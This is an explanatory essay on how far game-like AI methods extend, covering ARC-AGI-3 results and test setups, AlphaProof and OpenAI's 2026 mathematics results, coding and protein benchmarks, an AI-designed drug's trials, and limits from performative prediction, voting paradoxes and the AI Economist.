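In spring 2026, ARC Prize studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models often noticed what an action did but failed to infer a rule from it. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus had seen the bucket turn by its fourth step and the paint pour by its sixth, but it never combined the two.

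Knowledge of other games also misled the models. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, and it took another for Tetris, Frogger and Pong at different times. Winning a level could mislead them too. Opus completed the first level of one game in 37 actions, wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. The agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun had a similar problem, because a wrong rule had worked just as well as the right one until the level changed.

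Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 sometimes described the right theory without making a plan from it.

### What the test setup made them forget

Some of the models' difficulty came from the software around them. OpenAI found that the standard setup deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model kept only its past moves and brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

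The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the text could hold about 42 screens at most. One level of a public game takes people about 50 actions, so a model that played it just as well would no longer have had its first moves in the text by the end.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, had the model summarise them (compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

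GPT-6 Astra gained even more. Across levels of reasoning effort, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup and at least 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features. With reasoning effort set to "none", its score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. There should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain probably came from a better record of the game. The best run with memory cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best standard run.

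But memory doesn't explain all of the progress. In the standard setup, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September.

### The models Astra wrote for itself

One thing that stood out to ARC Prize in Astra's replays was that the model took notes on each game in a compact, improvised algebra. In a game with adjustable rods, Astra recorded each rod's length and the coordinates of the control that changed it, then wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In another game it noted the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. Earlier models had written similar but less precise notes.

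Such notes are a world model in words and symbols. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models go further and write each game's rules as a program. The model tests the program against the moves made so far, corrects it, and uses it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this method scored 99% on the public games in July. Errors in learned simulators usually accumulate over a long plan, but these games involve no chance, so a program with the right rules makes no errors.

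Zeng and colleagues designed that procedure for the models, but Astra built comparable tools itself when the foundation gave it a place to run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against the screen.

With memory features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because the human players had no notepad and earned a bonus for finishing games but not for using fewer actions. OpenAI points out that models aren't told how the benchmark scores them either.

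The score also counts only experience within each game, leaving out the prior knowledge that Chollet's formula includes. People have years of practice handling objects and often playing video games, while Astra was trained on more text than anyone could read. Restricting the games to basic ideas reduces this problem, but the score still doesn't measure how efficiently Astra acquired the general ability to work out a game.

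### Which setup is fair

The foundation at first refused to use special software, or "harnesses", for official scores, because it wanted to measure the model and not the ingenuity of whoever built the software. *ARC-AGI-3* supports this decision with a test of a harness from Duke University. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

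OpenAI objected that the standard setup left out features it uses in its own products. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in response, ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. But he accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. Since September the foundation has published results for both setups.

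Chollet's distinction seems right. Remembering earlier thoughts is useful in almost any long task, and no human tester had to forget theirs after every move. The standard setup is still useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, and using it can change how they rank. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% in the standard setup.

Comparisons across setups are misleading, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had saturated the benchmark with 99.9%, and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard setup, where Astra scored 62.7%. The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2% has the further flaw that it compares a score on the public games with one on the harder hidden games.

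The foundation's contest allows harnesses made for the benchmark, but entries must run without internet access on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics card. Faisal reports that another team, Tufa Labs, won with 72.56% on the final ranking. These results show that a well-designed procedure can greatly improve a smaller model's performance, but people supplied part of the strategy.

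### What remains closed in these games

In April, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models could automate work only in domains that their training covered well and that gave exact feedback on correctness. Astra's success five months later is evidence against the first condition, if the hidden games are as unfamiliar as their designers intended. It doesn't test the second, because the games do give exact feedback by ending a level only when the player has won it.

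The organisers note that the games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals, and they don't consider Astra's result proof of human-level general intelligence. Players get no instructions, but the benchmark keeps most of what makes games easy to learn. The controls are few, a bad move harms nobody, and the designer has already decided what counts as winning. A player can therefore discover the goal by experiment. This would not work for a committee whose members want different things, because they have not agreed on a goal.

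High scores here also don't guarantee good results in ordinary work, since Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were among the models that fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's tests.

According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Scoring these tasks may be harder than counting moves, because a good new idea might not resemble anything the designers expected.

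## Mathematics, programming and natural science compared with games

Mathematics is closer to chess than any other field outside games, because a proof can be unlike anything mathematicians expected and still be easy to mark right or wrong. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step in a formal proof is explicit enough to check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are usually so many steps that a computer has to check them.

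### Formal proof as a game for one player

The proof language Lean has exact rules and no hidden information, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. But there is no fixed list of possible steps, and there is no opponent.

A step in Lean is usually a short piece of text called a tactic. Hubert and colleagues give the example `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, which could begin a proof that some prime number is larger than n. This tactic defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. If p were n or less, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, so it would also divide 1, which is impossible. The proof's main idea is to choose n! + 1. No rule book could list every such choice, because a tactic can introduce any number, function or intermediate claim that Lean can express.

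DeepMind's AlphaProof samples several tactics at each point and discards those that Lean rejects. If two tactics lead to the same situation, it merges them, which is hard to do when searching over ordinary text. It also samples more tactics at points that the search visits often.

Search is simpler without an opponent. AlphaZero has to commit to a move before its opponent can reply, but AlphaProof can keep one tree for the whole attempt and return to any part of it. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits the goal into parts, AlphaProof has to prove them all, but only the longest part counts towards the score. A split into two parts of six steps therefore scores −6, compared with −9 for parts of three and nine steps, which encourages the program to divide problems evenly.

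However, the lack of an opponent is a serious disadvantage for practice. Every game of Go starts from an empty board, and self-play produces all the later positions. No single starting point leads to all of mathematics in this way, so DeepMind needed a supply of problems.

### How AlphaProof got its practice

The team had a version of the language model Gemini translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, each in several ways, which produced about 80 million formal statements. Many were mistranslations. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the translator got only 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems right on the first attempt. These errors did little harm, because a mistranslated problem still gave AlphaProof a statement to prove or disprove. The training favoured problems that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others, which are informative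 for the same reason as games between equal players.

For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained further on the original and hundreds of thousands of variants. Gemini generated the variants by writing special cases, generalisations, analogies and possible intermediate steps, then varying the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds. What AlphaProof learned from the easier variants often enabled it to solve the original problem.

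| Computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants, 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Olympiad problems exclude geometry, and the Putnam is a competition for North American undergraduates. Fifty chip-days is 100 times as much computing as 12 chip-hours, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variants rather than the extra computing.

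At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. For each of the three, experts first translated the problem into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof then practiced on variants of it for two to three days. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

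### The proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, which made progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated one paper's argument and a construction that the other two relied on.

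*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples. Most of the others were general proofs, so the model did much more than try candidates until one worked.

About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers did. But Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given, which can differ from the statement in the paper.

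Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as meaningful, but no correct proof could exist. Accidentally writing a statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may have an easy proof.

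For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

Some mathematical statements are far harder to check than others. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions behind the statement take about 5,600 lines. Chess has no comparable task, since everyone agrees what checkmate is. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are generally optimistic about AI but warn that formalising everything in a hurry would probably do lasting damage.

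One of the October results has a formal statement of only nine lines. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, that no zero in the strip has a real part below 1/8. As a result, the number of primes below x can differ from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). The proof is 199 pages long and was checked in Lean. Leech and colleagues note that it did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

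### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains this proof and the October result it completes.

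For very large matrices, doubling n multiplies the work by 8 with the usual method and by 7 with Strassen's. An exponent of 2.371 lowers the factor to about 5.2, and 9/4 lowers it to about 4.8. Everyday computing will not get faster, because the exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become extremely large.

The proof that 9/4 is achievable appeared on 2 October, but it did not give an explicit algorithm. Human researchers supplied one before the end of the month. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the result and gives an algorithm, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives a constructive proof from first principles.

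According to OpenAI's November paper, no algorithm can beat the exponent 9/4. The argument assumes that one can, then uses it to repeatedly compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Companion papers give a size below which such networks can't shrink, so the algorithm can't exist. OpenAI reports that it has formalised the exponent in Lean for algorithms that only add, subtract and multiply.

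DeepMind's earlier program for finding matrix algorithms, which treated the search as a game, could not have produced this second result. Each algorithm it found showed that a certain speed was possible, but no number of games could show that every undiscovered algorithm was slower. OpenAI's model could address that question because a proof can cover infinitely many cases at once.

### What software tests leave out

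Programming languages also have exact rules, and running a program often takes little time and computing power. Automatic tests can then show whether it gives the right results in the cases someone thought to test, but not whether the code will be easy to change next year. For example, a programmer can fix a fault by copying 200 lines and changing one. The tests will pass, but anyone who later finds a mistake in the copied lines will have to correct it in both places.

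Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, introduced a benchmark in June 2026 that tries to measure this. For *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues asked more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects to write tasks based on their own code and say what would make them accept a change. Each task took over 40 hours to prepare. The criteria cover correctness, the quality of any new tests, style, and whether the change stays within scope. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other solutions get a weighted score.

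Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Its model solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

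In November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new version. This score is an average, not the share of changes a maintainer would accept. That share should be at least as high as the score, because failed solutions get zero and no solution can get more than 100%.

The two leading models lost about ten points on the new version, while the others lost 19 to 26. All six had scored much closer together on the older version. Cognition reports that models still struggle to work out what a user wants, respect unwritten constraints, and foresee the long-term effects of a change. Maintainers can judge some of this from experience, but nobody has an automatic test for it. Checking a proof requires no such test because an ugly proof is still valid, but a maintainer may have to work with ugly code for years.

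### AlphaFold and the value of old measurements

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Physicists can simulate folding atom by atom, but only in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second. A protein that takes a thousandth of a second to fold would need about 500 billion steps, so no program could practise on millions of proteins this way.

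AlphaFold learned instead from measured protein shapes, which laboratories had been adding to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. A single shape could take months or years to determine, but the laws of physics had not changed, so measurements from the 1970s were still valid examples decades later. Records can't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently, but this didn't matter for AlphaFold because predicting a shape doesn't involve an action. AlphaFold also compared the amino acid sequences of related proteins from many species. Positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein.

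Accuracy was easy to measure too. The usual score, GDT, is calculated by lining up the predicted shape with the measured one and averaging the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). If the percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70.

Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested methods for predicting the shapes of proteins. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, and teams submit predictions before seeing the answers, so they cannot succeed by memorising published shapes. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, and the organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to laboratory measurement.

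Few scientific problems have as many good records as working out the shape of a protein. A drug developer also needs to know more than the shape, including whether blocking the protein will help a patient and what else a drug will do in the body.

### Rentosertib, from design to Phase 3

Insilico Medicine used AI for two early steps in developing rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and is usually fatal within a few years. One program searched biological data and the scientific literature for a protein to target and identified an enzyme called TNIK. Another generated molecules that might block it. Feng Ren and colleagues described the work in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2024. The process took about 18 months, from the search for a target to a molecule ready for formal safety studies, and chemists had to make fewer than 80 molecules.

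| Stage | Dates | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Target and design | 2019 to early 2021 | AI proposed molecules; chemists made and tested them |
| First human trials | From late 2021 | Healthy volunteers took the drug to test its safety |
| Phase 2a | 2023 to 2024 | 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks |
| Phase 3 | From September 2026 | A larger trial to test whether it works |
| Approval | 2029 or 2030 at the earliest | Regulators decide |

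In the Phase 2a trial, 18 patients took the highest daily dose. The amount of air they could breathe out after a deep breath rose by 98 millilitres on average, and fell by 20 in the 17 patients on placebo. The groups were so small that the margins of error overlapped. The result was promising enough to justify a larger trial, but the 12-week trial was too short to show whether patients live longer.

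Insilico announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient in the trial had received a dose, and said it was the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. The whole process would then have taken more than ten years. AI-assisted design took about one and a half of those, so even instant design would have shortened the process by only about a seventh.

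AI might save more by raising the chance of success. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If better choices of target and molecule raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, companies would need half as many candidates for each approved drug, even if no trial got faster. We can't tell from rentosertib alone whether AI has this effect. We would need results from many drugs, and each takes years.

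### Choosing the problem

People chose the goal in all of these cases. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Science*, call solving a specified problem the "easy problem" of science and coming up with the problem the "hard problem". AlphaFold is one of their examples of the easy problem, although they acknowledge that such work can take a lot of engineering. Scientists had already decided that the input was a sequence, the output was a shape, and the error to reduce was the distance between predicted and measured positions.

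A program called STAHLp, which rediscovered the role of oxygen, illustrates the difference. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that metals gave off a substance called phlogiston when heated, yet some metals gained weight. STAHLp received two statements: that mercury consists of calx of mercury (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, and that the calx breaks down into mercury and a colourless gas. Together they imply that the calx contains itself, phlogiston and the gas. The program searched for the smallest correction that would remove this contradiction, and added the gas to the first statement.

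STAHLp's programmers chose the two relevant facts in hindsight, which let them avoid most of the work Antoine Lavoisier had to do. Most chemists on the European continent thought that air took no part in chemical combinations, so he first had to treat it as something that could. He also needed new equipment to compare the densities of different gases, and had to decide that the total weight before and after a reaction was what needed explaining. The evidence was mixed, and some experiments seemed to show that metals other than lead did not gain weight.

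*Artificial Intelligence for Science* makes a similar point about AI Feynman, a program that finds formulas in tables of data. It recovered Newton's law of gravity from a table with columns for the force, the two masses, their positions and the gravitational constant. Newton had to work out which quantities mattered.

Choosing a problem could become a game only if someone defined what counts as a good choice. AlphaProof's training does this on a small scale. Gemini generates variants of a hard problem, and the variants are useful if practising on them leads to a proof of the original. This works because a person has already picked the original problem. Hubert and colleagues describe building new theories as a considerable next step and mathematical taste as an open question.

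OpenAI's October release is not direct evidence that models can choose good problems, since the company supplied the list of 4,000, but solving those problems sometimes required new concepts. The November proof about matrix multiplication assigns tensors (tables of numbers that can have more than two dimensions) a "price" that behaves like a distance. The paper on the zeta function introduces a new sieve, a technique for counting primes by filtering out other numbers. At least in mathematics, AI systems can now make the kind of modest conceptual advances that graduate students regularly make, which Battleday and Gershman wrote in 2024 were still out of reach.

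Mathematicians know a new definition is useful as soon as it leads to a valid proof of something they wanted to know. Lavoisier had no such test for his idea of including air, and needed years of experiments to find out whether it was useful.

There is still little direct evidence that models can pose fruitful questions. On the TASTE benchmark, even the best model's choice between two proposals often differed from the researchers' choice. Historical discoveries, such as that of oxygen, make poor tests because current models' training data already describes them. It would be more convincing if other scientists took up questions that a model had posed and learned something from them. Leech and colleagues report that four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the zeta result and that outside work has already built on it. This shows that a model's answer can be fruitful, but nobody has yet assembled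 a similar record for the questions models pose.

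## Politics and business: changing rules, reacting people, disputed goals

In politics and business, people can change the rules, and they read forecasts about themselves and act on them. The laws of chemistry, by contrast, stayed the same after Lavoisier published his theory, and chemists could not change them. People in politics and business also often disagree about what a good result would be.

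### Rule changes as moves

For decades, a minority in the United States Senate could block a president's nominee by refusing to end debate, because ending it took 60 of the 100 votes. In November 2013 the Democrats, who had a majority but fewer than 60 seats, voted to let a simple majority end debate on most nominees. In April 2017 the Republicans extended this to Supreme Court nominees, after a motion to end debate on Neil Gorsuch got only 55 votes. The Senate confirmed him the next day by 54 to 45.

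The Senate's written rules required a two-thirds vote to end debate on a change to them. Each majority got around this by voting to overturn a ruling of the presiding officer, which took only a simple majority. Treating rule changes as moves in a larger game with fixed rules would therefore have failed here, because a simulator built from the written rules would have classed the decisive move as illegal.

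Companies change rules too. A California law that took effect in January 2020 made it much harder for firms to treat workers as independent contractors. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure that exempted their drivers, and about 59% of voters approved it that November. A program trained to set fares and match drivers with passengers could not have found this move, because it could choose only prices and routes.

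A new product feature can have the same effect on other firms. In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask users' permission before tracking them across other companies' apps. In February 2022, Meta told investors that the change would reduce its sales that year by about $10 billion. Meta's advertising systems had learned from records that linked ads to later purchases, and it stopped receiving many of those records.

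Data from before such a change can make predictions worse. Suppose a minority blocked 200 nominees with majority support under the old Senate rule, and the Senate confirmed ten such nominees under the new one. A program that weights all these records equally would estimate the next such nominee's chance of confirmation at 10/210, or about 5%, when the true figure is close to 100%. Dropping the old records removes the error but leaves only ten cases. AlphaGo Zero also discarded old games as it trained, but it could quickly play thousands more.

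Old records can also mislead because the old rule shaped what people tried. When confirmation took 60 votes, presidents had a reason to choose nominees whom some members of the other party would accept. A program that learned from those choices might keep recommending such nominees after the rule changed.

### Forecasts that people act on

A forecast of rain doesn't affect the rain, but a forecast about people can change what they do. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described what he called self-fulfilling prophecies, in which a false belief leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his main example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank, which has lent most of it out, fails. Anyone who checks the forecast against the result will conclude that the rumour was right. Forecasts can also defeat themselves, as when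 drivers hear that a traffic jam is coming and stay at home.

The investor George Soros built a theory of financial markets on a similar loop, which he called reflexivity, in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). Investors' beliefs affect prices, prices affect the businesses behind them, and the changes in those businesses then seem to confirm the beliefs. One of his cases was the boom in American conglomerates in the 1960s. In a simplified example, a company with a million shares earns £1 million, or £1 a share. Investors expect fast growth and pay £20 a share. The company issues 500,000 new shares, worth £10 million, to buy a dull firm that also earns £1 million. It now earns £2 million on 1.5 million shares, or £1.33 a share. Earnings per share have grown by a third, as investors expected, although neither business has improved. The growth lasts only while the company can find more firms to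 buy and investors keep paying a high price for its shares.

The economist Robert Lucas drew a conclusion for policy in 1976. The Lucas critique is the argument that relationships in past data are a poor guide to a new policy, because people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect. His examples included the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that, in percentages,

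unemployment = 5 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years people expect inflation of 2%, while actual inflation varies between 0% and 4%. Unemployment is 6% in years when inflation is zero and 4% in years when it is 4%. A government that trusts this pattern might aim for permanent inflation of 6%, hoping to reduce unemployment to 3%. But once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%, while inflation remains higher than before.

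This resembles Goodhart's law, but Lucas also suggested a remedy. Economists should model what people want and what they can do, which a change of policy doesn't alter, and use that to predict how people will behave.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put such loops into the language of machine learning. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when someone uses a model with settings θ. If the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on an example z, its performative risk is

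PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

The settings appear twice because they affect both the predictions and the data. Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining, which means choosing the settings that would have done best on the latest data:

next θ = the θ′ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ′), with z drawn from D(current θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

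One of the paper's proofs uses a single-variable case that can represent a widely read forecast of house prices. The forecaster predicts a rise of θ percent, buyers respond, and prices actually rise by 1 + εθ percent, where ε measures how strongly buyers respond. If the loss is squared error, retraining sets each new forecast equal to the last actual rise.

| Forecast | Weak response (ε = 0.5) | Strong response (ε = 1.5) |
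|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 |
| 2nd | 1 | 1 |
| 3rd | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4th | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 5th | 1.875 | 8.125 |
| Eventually | 2 | grows without limit |

With the weak response, the forecasts settle at 2%, since a forecast of 2% produces a rise of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2%. With the strong response, a forecast of −2% would also be exactly right, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always settles if ε is below γ/β, where γ is the minimum curvature of the loss and β limits how fast its slope can change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the threshold is 1.

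Sometimes retraining never settles on a stable forecast, because people react to each new one. Suppose an app forecasts the chance of a traffic jam. If the forecast is at least ½, drivers avoid the road and no jam forms. If it is lower, they all take the road and it jams. Retraining therefore switches the forecast between 1 and 0 forever. Even the forecast with the smallest error, ½, is always off by ½.

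The team also tested retraining in a simulation that used credit records for 18,357 people. Applicants could adjust three of the ten facts a bank used, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change these facts only a little, but failed to settle when they could change them a lot.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, describes a gentler version of retraining that penalises large jumps. The penalty helps when people react against a forecast. If ε is −1.5 in the house price example, the forecasts swing more and more widely under full retraining, but settle at 0.4 if each moves only halfway to the new answer. The penalty does not help with the strong response in the table, where the forecasts keep moving in one direction. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves stability for a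 broad class of learning methods, those whose average regret shrinks towards zero, as it does in the poker algorithms.

A stable model can still perform badly, though. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out that retraining can settle on the model with the highest performative risk. Suppose a bus company runs θ buses and earns θz − θ²/2, where z is demand. For any fixed demand, the best number of buses is z. But passengers leave when there are fewer buses, so z = 0.75θ. A company with 100 buses sees demand for 75 and cuts to 75, then sees demand for about 56 and cuts again. Its profit falls from 2,500 to 1,406 to 791, and it eventually settles at no buses and no profit. Each cut was the best choice for the latest demand data, but adding buses would have raised profit each time.

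The theory also assumes that D(θ) stays fixed, so using the same model twice produces the same data. But people who have been through one housing bubble may respond differently to the next forecast, and a new law can change how they can respond.

### Disagreement about the goal

In these examples, everyone knew what the forecaster or the company wanted. In public policy, there is often no agreed goal. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber called such problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil. One of their examples of the opposite, a "tame" problem, was finding a checkmate in five moves.

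Several of Rittel and Webber's ten marks of a wicked problem describe the lack of something that games have. A wicked problem has no list of permitted moves and no test that shows at once whether a solution worked. Every attempt has lasting consequences, so nobody can practise. Another mark is that people cannot state the problem without already leaning towards a solution. A city that describes homelessness as a shortage of housing will build homes, while one that describes it as a matter of addiction will fund treatment. Rittel and Webber concluded that in a society with many different values "there is nothing like the undisputable public good".

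One might expect voting to supply the missing goal. Suppose three councillors rank three uses for the same money:

| Councillor | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | Clinic | Road | Tax cut |
| Ben | Road | Tax cut | Clinic |
| Chloe | Tax cut | Clinic | Road |

Three councillors, Amira, Ben and Chloe, must choose between a clinic, a road and a tax cut. Amira and Chloe prefer the clinic to the road, Amira and Ben prefer the road to the tax cut, and Ben and Chloe prefer the tax cut to the clinic. Each councillor has a consistent ranking, but every option loses to another in a majority vote. If the council first chooses between the clinic and the road, and then between the winner and the tax cut, the tax cut wins. If it starts with the road and the tax cut, the clinic wins. Whoever sets the order of voting therefore decides the result. A program rewarded for replacing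 each plan with one that a majority prefers would never stop replacing plans.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. Suppose also that the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Then one person must be a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

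Collective choice can still work despite the theorem. If the options lie along a line, such as levels of spending, and everyone prefers levels closer to their own ideal, majority voting produces no cycles. A rule can also avoid the theorem's limits by counting how strongly people feel, but then someone has to decide how to compare the strength of Amira's feelings with Ben's.

In *How Twitter Gamifies Communication*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that games offer "value clarity". Players know exactly what to aim for and afterwards how well they did, and points put every achievement on one scale. In ordinary life, he has no precise way to compare a day of work with taking his children to the aquarium. A game's designer can make values clear by inventing them, but anyone who scores an existing activity has to simplify values that people already hold. When Disney ranked its hospitality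 workers by speed on leaderboards, productivity rose, but so did injuries, and the workers called the system an "electronic whip".

Nguyen's *Value Capture* describes a further risk, that people come to care about the score instead of the richer values it stood for. They may then not notice when the score stops reflecting those values.

The philosopher Elijah Millgram objects that games are a poor guide to life because in life people have to work out which goals to adopt. In *Games Unlike Life* (2023), Nguyen replies that players do consider their goals when they choose which game to play. That is true of people but not of AlphaZero, which did not choose to play chess.

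### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), from the software company Salesforce, turns tax policy into a game. Four simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. More skilled workers earn more for the same house. Neural networks control both the workers and a planner that sets taxes. Each run lasts ten tax years, and at the start of each year the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets. The simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers.

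Both sides learn by reinforcement learning. A worker's reward rises with money, though each extra coin adds less, and falls with labour. The planner's main reward was

equality × productivity

where productivity is total income and equality is 1 minus the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income.

The planner scored 16% higher on this measure than the economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known formula for optimal taxes. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, so their product was about 31% higher. Someone who cared only about total income would judge the same result a failure, and the simulation offers no way to decide which goal is right.

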